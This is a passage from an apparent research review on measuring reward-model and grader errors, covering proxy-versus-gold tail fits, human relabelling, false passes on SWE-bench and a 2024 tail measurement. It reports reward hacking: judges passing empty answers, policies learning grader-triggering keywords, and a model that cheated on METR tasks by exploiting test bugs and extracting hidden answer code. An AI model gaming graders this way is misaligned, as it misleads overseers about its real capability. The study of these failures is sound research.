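If someone multiplies the gold score by the wrong constant $c$ when matching its units to the proxy's, the measured difference is $U - cV = X + (1-c)V$. As long as $V$ has light tails on both sides, the extra term $(1-c)V$ cannot create a heavy tail or hide one in the limit, though it can make the estimate less accurate in a finite sample.

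Large datasets for this comparison already exist. Khalaf and colleagues scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with every proxy, and an existing dataset provided gold scores for the same answers. That gives about ten million differences per proxy. For a single prompt, the top 1% is 126 answers, enough to estimate a tail index near zero with a standard error of about 0.09 if the threshold is high enough. Aouad and colleagues have another million pairs for each of their proxies. But both groups report average rewards, and there seems to be no published tail fit of $U - V$ for a learned reward model with a gold model's scores used for $V$.

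*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes closest. It compares seven deliberately degraded graders with an exact one that can be computed throughout, so the error of every decision is observable. Its table gives a single reward gap for each grader, from 0.05 for one with slight noise to 0.63 for one that scores only outcomes. The outcome-only grader ranked the worse of two texts higher about half the time. These figures summarize errors that the researchers designed, so they don't show the shape of a trained reward model's error tail.

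Measuring every difference between the proxy and gold models' scores would not be enough to tell how much harm those differences do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the growth of the true reward during policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning. An error's group depends on the initial policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the error itself.

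### When the gold model is wrong too

The main objection to this whole approach is that the gold model is itself a learned reward model, with errors that the proxy may share. Write $G$ for the gold reward. The error that matters then has two parts:

$$U - V = (U - G) + (G - V).$$

Gold-model experiments measure only the first part, $U - G$, which is how far the proxy's scores are from the gold model's. If a proxy learned all of the gold model's mistakes, $U - G$ would be close to zero and the proxy would look excellent.

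In the riddle, for example, the gold model gave the pothole answer 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48. By the gold score, the output improved from $n = 10$ to $n = 30{,}000$, though most people would surely disagree. Gao and colleagues list both concerns among their limitations. Substantial correlation between reward models may keep the results from transferring to real settings, and the design leaves out any mismatch between labels and what people really want.

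One reply is that shared errors mostly hide overoptimization. When the proxy and gold models make the same mistake, the gold score stays high, so a gold score that falls anyway is evidence of overoptimization. This argument is convincing for the existence of overoptimization, but less so for the shape of the tail. If $U - G$ were heavy-tailed, $U - V$ would be too, unless the gold model sometimes underrates outputs just as extremely. But even if $U - G$ were light-tailed, $G - V$ could have a heavy tail, and so could their sum, $U - V$.

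Another response is to make the two models less alike. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both the gold and proxy models, while Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from Qwen3. Using different model families removes one source of shared errors, but not the main one, because the proxies still learn from the gold model's labels, including any systematic errors in them. Random label noise doesn't help either, because it isn't a systematic error that both models could share.

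The more thorough solution is to use a gold reward that is not a learned model, such as human labels or checked answers. Gui and colleagues used answers whose correctness a program can verify. In their controlled test, four reward models scored 256 answers to each problem in two sets of mathematics questions. When the reward models saw both question and answer, correctness showed no statistically clear decline. When they saw only the answer, correctness for one model peaked at $n = 4$ on the harder set and fell by about 6 percentage points by $n = 256$. In a separate collection with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. So the decline typical of small proxies and learned gold models is not universal, at least for these values of $n$.

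Checked answers also make the tail of the error easier to observe. If $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error of a wrong answer is its score. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above $s$, against $s$. For independent errors, the slope keeps steepening if the tail is normal, settles at a constant if it is exponential and flattens towards zero if it is heavy. The scores of correct answers also matter. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving with heavy-tailed scores, provided that correct answers dominate the tail.

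## Human relabelling of the outputs a reward model scores highest

Human judges don't make the errors that two learned models share, but they are slow, so researchers have to choose which outputs to show them. In one design, the researcher samples many outputs from the base policy, scores them all with the proxy reward model and asks people to judge only the top band, say the highest-scoring 0.1%. The researcher then compares the judgements with what the scores predicted.

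Reward models usually learn from pairs of outputs, and the difference between two scores stands for the odds that people prefer one output to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U_A - U_B)}}.$$

The formula predicts that people choose $A$ 73% of the time when its lead is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 98% when it is 4. If people choose the top-scored outputs less often than that, the reward model has overrated them. The formula also puts the true reward $V$ in the same units as $U$, because $V$ is the score that would have predicted people's choices correctly.

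In a variant of this design, people judge outputs from a policy that has already been trained against the score. These outputs reach much higher scores, but they don't come from the base policy. The two best-known early studies relied mainly on this variant.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using 64,832 human comparisons between summaries. To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained several policies against an earlier one, with KL penalties of different strengths. This reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 of the comparisons. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with summaries written by the original posters. The paper doesn't report how many labels this experiment used.

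Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference. In one summary from the most heavily optimized policy, at a KL divergence of about 250, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" a fridge repair, and the text ends with "pls halp". Nearly all the printed examples repeat these phrases regardless of the post's topic, though Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still convey the rough gist.

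Summaries worse than the base policy's are evidence against independent errors, as is a falling gold score, unless training strayed far from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Most of these summaries also exploit the same few mistakes, so a thousand of them are much less useful for fitting a tail than a thousand independent observations would be.

The labellers also judged best-of-n summaries with $n$ up to 2,048, a KL divergence of about 6.6 nats. At the same average proxy reward, best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the base policy. The paper does not show the data for this comparison. The result gives some support for relabelling best-of-n outputs instead of outputs from a trained policy, but only up to the scores that best-of-n can reach.

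### Preference models at high scores

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how far they could trust Anthropic's reward models, which they call preference models. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two replies at each turn. For helpfulness, they made 44,000 comparisons with an initial model, 52,000 with models that used best-of-n (mostly with $n = 16$), and 22,000 with models trained with RLHF. They made another 44,000 comparisons for harmlessness.

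On held-out data, preference models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, meaning that people's choices matched the frequencies predicted from score differences. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident. But when Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as the threshold rose. Their final preference model's agreement with crowdworkers also fell, from 74% on comparisons from the initial model to 70% on those from best-of-n and 67% on those from RLHF-trained models.

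These declines in accuracy don't necessarily mean that the reward model's errors are growing. Bai and colleagues point out that good replies may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contain fewer of them, and that two high-scoring replies have similar scores. The last effect alone can account for a large drop. For scores of 5.0 and 5.2, the formula predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring reply 55% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on 45% of such pairs. A better test would compare accuracy in the top band with the accuracy the formula predicts for the same pairs.

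In a more direct test, crowdworkers compared snapshots of a policy taken during RLHF. The preference model predicted far larger gains than the crowdworkers' choices supported. Some of this gap arose because the predictions used replies to existing conversations, whereas in the human test the competing models had also written the earlier replies. Using the preference model to score the conversations from the human test removed a significant part of the gap.

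Bai and colleagues also let the preference model choose the winner of each comparison and recalculated the ratings from its choices. The result was much the same as with the scores, but this doesn't establish that the model gets the order wrong as well as the size of the difference, because always picking the higher score discards the model's uncertainty. If the later snapshot's reply were better by exactly 1 on every prompt, a perfect preference model would pick it every time, while people would pick it 73% of the time, so the two sets of ratings would differ even though the model had made no errors.

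In a separate test of best-of-$n$, crowdworkers preferred outputs chosen with larger values of $n$, up to 64, so there was no sign of overoptimization in that range.

To improve the preference model at high scores, the team kept collecting comparisons from its latest policies and retraining. In a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose preference model was trained on all three sources to one whose preference model was trained only on the initial model's replies. This is good practice for training, but it complicates measurement because training the next reward model on labels from the top band changes the errors those labels were used to measure.

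### More recent checks

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines graders that score answers against a list of criteria. Two authors scored responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, using the same criteria as the automated judge that served as the gold reward. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

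This supports using the judge for average rewards. It is only weak evidence about the tail, because the steps were sampled at random rather than chosen for their high scores, and an average doesn't show how large individual errors are.

Other recent studies look at high scores without human judges. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares a reward model's preference scores with win rates judged by DeepSeek-V3, a language model. The two agree at lower scores, but the relationship weakens above a preference score of about 0.8. If that score is read as a probability, 0.8 corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 in the formula above, so the agreement starts to weaken well before the extreme tail.

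*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a wrong answer that scored higher than 99.8% of all scored answers. The answer is long, contains several steps of mathematical reasoning and ignores the required format. One example cannot show how common such answers are near the top, so measuring that would take a labelled sample from the top band.

Studies of calibration over all scores cannot replace human relabelling of the highest-scoring outputs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the expected calibration error of reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2. This error is an average gap between confidence and accuracy, so even complete failure on one comparison in a thousand would add at most 0.001 to it. *CHARM* (2025) uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two language models, but it uses them to find which language models a reward model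 overrates overall.

### From choices to sizes

A choice between two outputs shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly notes that the value from an image reward model often fails to measure how good a sample is, even when the model predicts people's preferences accurately. Estimating $X$ for one output therefore takes repeated choices and a formula that turns them into distances.

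Suppose that 100 people compare an output with a fixed reference output whose true reward is set at 0. If 50 of them choose the output, the formula puts its true reward at 0, with a standard error of 0.2. If the reward model scored it 6 higher than the reference, the error is about 6, with the same standard error. But if nobody chooses an output with that score, its true reward could be anywhere below about −3.5, and the error anywhere above about 9.5. The labels are therefore least informative about the worst outputs, which have the largest errors for a given score.

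Comparing very bad outputs with a worse reference would help if differences add up along the chain of comparisons, but Bai and colleagues doubt that they do. If $A$ leads $B$ by 2 and $B$ leads $C$ by 2, they would expect $A$ to lead $C$ by less than 4.

The choice of formula matters even more, because it can determine the shape of the tail. The logistic formula above is the usual one, but the cumulative distribution of a normal or a Cauchy variable would also turn a difference in quality into a probability. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with power-law tails. The table shows how far below the reference each formula places an output.

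| Share of people who choose the output | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.1 | 318 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 3.7 | 3,183 |

If all shares between 0 and 100% were equally common among the outputs, the same human choices would give the distances an exponential tail under the logistic formula, a normal tail under the normal formula and a power-law tail with $\xi = 1$ under the Cauchy formula. A tail index for $X$ estimated from pairwise labels therefore depends partly on the formula the researcher assumed.

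The logistic formula is a good choice because the reward model was trained with it, so $U$ and $V$ get the same units. But this is not evidence that people actually choose according to the formula when one output is far better than the other. Chains of comparisons can test that. If $A$ beats $B$ 90% of the time and $B$ beats $C$ 90% of the time, $A$ should beat $C$ 98.8% of the time under the logistic formula, 99.5% under the normal one and 94.9% under the Cauchy one. Telling the logistic and normal formulas apart would take about a thousand choices between $A$ and $C$.

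Numerical ratings need no formula, but they are capped. Stiennon and colleagues also had labellers rate summaries from 1 to 7, and 45% of the summaries from their best policy received a 7. An error on this scale cannot exceed 6 points, and the ratings cannot distinguish an excellent summary from a very good one when both receive a 7.

### Disagreement and shared mistakes

Labellers often disagree, and they seem to disagree more about optimized outputs. Stiennon and colleagues report that two labellers agreed on 71% of comparisons between summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model before it was trained on human feedback, but on only 60% afterwards (with a standard error of about 6 points). The reward model's agreement with labellers fell from 70% to 62%. Labellers' agreement with each other fell by about as much, so this drop need not mean that the reward model's errors had grown.

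Random mistakes by labellers can also hide large reward-model errors. If labellers pick the wrong output 5% of the time, however obvious the difference, no output can win less than 5% or more than 95% of its comparisons. The logistic formula then never gives a distance above 2.9, no matter how many labels the researcher collects. Correcting for this requires knowing the mistake rate. Combining labels helps when the mistakes are independent. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

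Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with because the reward model learns them from the labels. Bai and colleagues did not expect crowdworkers to check facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on these choices would probably learn to give such replies high scores. If the same people relabelled its top outputs, they would confirm the mistake.

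Human labellers and reward models may also share a bias towards longer outputs. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits. Their larger reward model preferred the improved version 89% of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, but only 66% of the time when the edit shortened it. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 89% and 76% of the time, respectively. Another possible explanation is that the longer edits were bigger improvements.

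Some of the most confident mistakes by Bai and colleagues' preference model came when it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer explained American presidential elections and gave the wrong number of electors. Researchers had written that answer by hand, so it is little evidence of how often the base policy would produce one like it. Still, a labeller who didn't know the number might well have preferred it too.

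Careful supervision of labellers reduces the problem. In an earlier project, labellers had rated summaries highly that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers and gave them regular feedback. On one set of comparisons, these labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues did not select crowdworkers for agreement, and their crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time on average. Even well-trained labellers may misjudge technical outputs, so some studies use experts, for instance to review code that has passed its tests.

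### The label budget

Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 between the tail indices of two models requires 1,570 outputs from the tail. If the tail is the top 0.1% by proxy reward, a researcher has to generate and score 1.57 million outputs per model, but people need to label only 1,570 of them.

One comparison for each of the 1,570 outputs in the top band is enough to estimate how often people prefer the band to a reference, with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points, but not to measure individual errors. At 100 comparisons per output, as in the example above, the total rises to 157,000, about as many as in all of the datasets that Bai and colleagues collected. Measuring the tail for a single prompt requires all 1.57 million outputs to answer that prompt. If they were spread over a thousand prompts, each prompt would contribute one or two outputs to the top band,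 far too few to fit a tail.

These savings also depend on selecting by $U$, and the outputs with the highest scores do not necessarily have the largest errors. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal with equal spread, only about 17% of the largest 0.1% of errors belong to outputs in the top 0.1% by score. If the spread of $V$ is twice that of $X$, the share drops to about 4%. The rest of these errors belong to outputs whose true reward is too low for even a large error to put them in the top 0.1%.

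Heavy-tailed errors are easier to find this way. When $X$ is heavy-tailed and independent of a light-tailed $V$, a very large error is usually enough by itself to push an output into the top band, so a top-band study would have a good chance of finding these errors if it scored enough outputs. It could still miss large errors on very bad outputs with ordinary scores, so it cannot establish that the tail of $X$ as a whole is light.

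This omission matters little for predicting what best-of-n will select. To estimate the tail of $X$, however, the researcher would also have to label a random sample of the other outputs and weight the two groups by how common they are. This again requires many labels, because large errors are rare in a random sample. Only one or two of 1,570 randomly chosen outputs would be likely to have errors in the largest 0.1%, and finding 1,570 such errors by random labelling would mean labelling all 1.57 million outputs.

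## Checking the outputs that automated graders pass

Many graders only pass or fail an output. A test suite passes a program if every test succeeds, and a language model acting as judge may answer only yes or no. Let $U = 1$ for a pass and $U = 0$ for a failure, and let the true reward $V$ be 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The error $X = U - V$ is then 1 when a wrong output passes, −1 when a correct output fails, and 0 otherwise. No error can exceed 1, so there is no long tail to fit, and we instead measure the share of passed outputs that are wrong.

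Checking passes is easier than relabelling the outputs with the highest scores on a continuous scale, because all passes have the same score and experts can check a random sample of them. By checking 400 passes, experts can estimate the share that are wrong to within about 5 percentage points.

### Error rates and wrong passes

That share depends on more than the grader. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, describe a grader by its false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the chance that a wrong output passes, and its false-negative rate $\rho^-$, the chance that a correct output fails. If a fraction $p$ of all outputs is correct, then

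$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1-p)\,\rho^+}{(1-p)\,\rho^+ + p\,(1-\rho^-)}.$$

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are correct, and the grader passes all the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Then 100 correct and 99 wrong outputs pass, so about half of the passes are wrong, even though the grader misjudges fewer than 1% of the outputs. If half of the outputs were correct, the same grader would pass 5,000 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, and only about 1% of the passes would be wrong.

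The table repeats the calculation with two pairs of error rates from the survey. The first is for a language-model judge on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with $\rho^+ = 33.6\%$ and $\rho^- = 16.2\%$. The second is for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of correct ones.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Wrong passes, grader in the example | Wrong passes, language-model judge | Wrong passes, AceMath-7B-RM |
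|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 98% | 77% |
| 10% | 8% | 78% | 23% |
| 50% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.4% |

The calculation assumes that error rates stay fixed as the outputs improve, but real graders' error rates can change. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without access to reference answers whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers got stronger. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to spot.

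### Searching through more candidates

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) reports an early case of accuracy falling when a grader chose from too many candidates. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that estimates the probability that a solution to a grade-school math problem is correct, and used it for best-of-n selection. With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates per problem, a KL divergence of about 5 nats, and then began to fall. They suggest that the search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier.

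The verifier's score is a probability, so its error could never exceed 1, but accuracy still fell. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the decline means that, averaged over problems, solutions near the very top were correct less often than those slightly further down. Letting several top candidates vote on the final answer helped. With 3,200 candidates, about 30 voters, or the top 1%, worked best.

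With a pass/fail grader, the usual procedure is to draw outputs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this procedure on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems with few tests per problem. They drew at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, then ran the passing programs on much larger test sets. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among their passes, as the formula would predict from their lower $p$. Drawing more programs for a problem doesn't change that share, so more computing can't raise accuracy above a certain ceiling.

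Across a whole set of problems, the share of wrong passes even grew with the number of attempts, because outputs for the easy problems pass early. Suppose the grader from the example checks a model whose outputs are correct 50% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the rest. About 3% of first-attempt passes are wrong, because nearly all of those passes are on easy problems. If the model keeps trying until every problem has a pass, about 25% of the passes are wrong.

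Stroebl and colleagues also penalized each wrong pass by 0 to 8 times the benefit of a correct one. When the penalty was 4 times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. Penalties of this kind could bring back a long tail. A wrong program may round a number badly or delete a database, and if $V$ measured the damage instead of correctness, $X$ could be far larger than 1.

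The larger test sets are also an imperfect gold reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the original MBPP tests passed 15.3% of the base-model programs that extended tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of those passed programs were actually wrong.

### Language-model judges

Language-model judges tend to err by passing outputs they should fail. On MATH-500, the judge in the table passed a third of the wrong answers, while a rule-based checker passed none of them but failed 10.4% of the correct ones. Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading models together amount to about two independent votes.

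These rates come from ordinary attempts to answer the question, but an optimizer isn't limited to those. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that some judges passed answers with no content up to 80% of the time, even when they had the correct answer to compare against.

A base policy might produce such answers so rarely that they would hardly affect the share of wrong passes in a random sample, but training can make them common. In the example with 1% correct outputs, a policy that produces only passing outputs, in the base policy's proportions, has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the base policy, and half of its outputs are correct. A policy that produces only the correct passes and one that produces only the wrong passes each have a divergence of 4.6 nats. All three get the maximum proxy reward. With a KL penalty, the mixed policy scores slightly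 higher than the other two, which score the same even though one is always correct and the other always wrong.

How wrong passes affect training depends on whether the policy can learn what triggers them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may cause accuracy to stall or collapse, sometimes even when those errors are rare at the start. One experiment they describe used arithmetic problems and a grader that wrongly passed answers containing a particular keyword. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. A different keyword that worked only half the time was not worth learning, and the policy did not exploit it. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models and from mathematics, so it may not carry over to other settings.

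### Code that passes its tests

The best-studied examples of incorrect code that passes automated grading in realistic software come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each issue, and the patch is graded with hidden tests, taken only from the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran all of the projects' tests on passing patches from three AI tools, and 7.8% failed.

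Wang and colleagues then had a language model write new tests to distinguish each patch's behaviour from that of the developers' own fix. These tests found different behaviour in 29.6% of passing patches. Different behaviour is not necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect, give or take about 10 percentage points. Overall, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong.

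As far as anyone knows, the tools that wrote those patches were genuinely trying to fix the issue. Searching for wrong patches on purpose gives more worrying results. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 28.5% of them, an automated attacker found a patch that passed but was known to be incorrect. This figure can't be compared with the 11% because it is a share of tasks, while the 11% is a share of passes. The share of tasks is closer to what matters under hard optimization, which needs only one wrong patch per task that reliably passes.

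Software projects also expect a patch to do more than pass tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches as if deciding whether to merge them. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

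METR therefore divides the models' acceptance rates by the human acceptance rate of 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this correction, maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the passing patches. The correction is rough, because with 47 patches the human rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected value of a raw 34% between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The correction also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch from a model as a good patch from a person.

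Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, but others were just verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches in the second group are wrong passes only if $V$ means "a maintainer would accept this" and not "this works", so the result doesn't show a false-positive problem five times worse than the one Wang and colleagues found. METR also points out that the models had no chance to revise their patches after feedback, which human developers normally do.

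An earlier METR study, *Research Update* (2025), used an even broader standard. METR's own staff counted a patch as complete only if it had no serious failing in functionality, tests, documentation, formatting or general code quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% (±19 points) of the 18 tasks, and METR concluded that such test scores overestimate what the model can do. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so comparing the two studies can't show whether models have improved.

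### Grader errors in a time horizon

Wrongly passing an output is an error of size 1, but these errors can add up to a much larger error in a number calculated from the passes. METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the measurement uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

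In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
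|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The first two differ only in whether a set of passes counts as wrong, but one is at least 24 times the other. The long tasks probably explain most of the gap, because they largely determine where the success rate drops to 50%, and discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of them.

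Counting cheating as failure gives 11.3 hours, but the true figure may be higher or lower. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model. Undetected cheating would overrate it, since it counts as success under all three treatments. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

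### Correct outputs that fail

A correct output that fails has an error of −1, so it is in the lower tail of $X$. Optimization doesn't select for such outputs, because they get no reward, but they make passes less reliable. If the grader in the opening example also failed half of the correct outputs, 50 correct and 99 wrong ones would pass, and the share of wrong passes would rise from about a half to about two-thirds.

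OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description hadn't mentioned. One test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

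The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full benchmark. Since OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the rest, and the audit gives no estimate of how many passes are wrong.

METR's maintainers found far fewer wrong failures. Among 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, they found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two studies also differ because OpenAI counted problems with faulty tests, whereas METR counted patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that fails a faulty test may have real faults as well.

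Faulty tests can make a pass misleading even when the patch is correct. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the project's release notes to guess a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. Such a patch may work, but its pass partly reflects what the model saw in training.

Rule-based checkers in mathematics have a simpler form of the same weakness, because they may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes these mistaken rejections as particularly common in training on mathematics. In an audit for *TinyV* (2025), which Gupta and Joshi summarize, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct.

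A single grader can both pass wrong outputs and fail correct ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Many of these have overly strict tests, but human reviewers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review. The benchmark's overall pass rate cannot reveal such errors, because it would still be right if wrong passes and wrong failures were equally common, however many there were.

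## The 2024 tail measurement on the Pythia and Starling reward models

Reward models score on a continuous scale, so their errors can have a long tail, unlike those of pass/fail graders. Kwa and colleagues tried to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. They tested two open models that had done reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark: a small OpenAssistant model based on the language model Pythia 1.4B, and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. The experiment took only about 13 hours on a single H100 GPU.

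### The texts they scored

For the first test, Kwa and colleagues generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, choosing every token uniformly at random. The paper is inconsistent about which models scored the sequences. They name Pythia 1.4B and Llama 7B-chat in the description of the method, but Starling instead of Llama in the plot's caption and the discussion of the results. Starling is almost certainly correct, because Llama 7B-chat is a chat model, not a reward model.

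For the second test, Llama 7B-chat wrote 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens, and Starling scored them. The texts were sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. According to the caption, each text started with five random tokens, so Llama was continuing a nonsense opening rather than answering a user's question. If every text had its own opening, the sample has only one output per prompt and can't show the tail for any single prompt.

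Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that bypasses chatbots' safety training. Such methods use the gradient of the score to estimate which token replacements will raise it, then test them. The search ran for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens, with three candidate replacements per position.

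### Reading the plots

| Texts | Reward model | Plot against the normal | Plot against the exponential | Hill plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia | roughly straight | none | none |
| Random tokens | Starling | heavier than normal | unclear, with one outlier | about 0.20 at higher values, erratic at lower ones |
| Written by Llama | Starling | roughly straight | bends downwards | never settles |

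All the plots for the texts written by Llama suggest a light tail. The histogram is skewed left, so the longer tail is on the side of low scores, which optimization avoids. Pythia's scores for random tokens also look normally distributed.

Starling's scores for random tokens are harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues call the result ambiguous, because the outlier could indicate a heavy tail, but they consider the Hill plot consistent with a light one. An estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a power law with the tail $x^{-5}$, but exponential data would give much the same estimate. For 30,000 exponential draws with mean 1, the expected values are:

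| Observations counted as the tail | Expected Hill estimate |
|---|---|
| 150 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.18 |
| 600 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 |

The expected estimate passes 0.20 at about 470 observations, where the usual standard error is only 0.009. A reader could easily mistake such a slow climb for a plateau on a plot that is noisy at one end.

The estimate also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Normally distributed scores with a mean one standard deviation below zero would give an estimate of about 0.21 from the top 1%, even though their tail is lighter than exponential. So neither the 0.20 estimate nor a single outlier is much evidence for either kind of tail.

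The difference would matter a great deal for optimization. If the true index is 0.20, the score that one text in a billion exceeds is eight times the score that one in 30,000 exceeds, compared with only twice for an exponential tail starting at zero.

A peaks-over-threshold fit would have been more informative. Zhou calls the 2024 measurement the closest earlier work to his own, but notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution or check whether the estimated parameters stayed stable. Fitting the 300 highest scores would give a standard error of about 0.07, so if the true index were 0.20, the estimate would usually be nearly three standard errors above zero.

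### The search result, recalculated

The best sequence that the search found had a score of 2.2377, compared with a mean of 0.3329 for the base policy. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,339.7, far too low for it ever to turn up in a random sample. Kwa and colleagues consider a policy that produces this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is about

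$$0.01 \times (\ln 0.01 + 1339.7) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats},$$

and its average reward is higher by

$$0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329) \approx 0.019.$$

The paper gives the gain as 0.02571, which doesn't follow from these figures. Adding 0.3329 instead of subtracting it gives that result, so either the calculation contains a sign error or the base mean was −0.3329. The gain is tiny in both cases.

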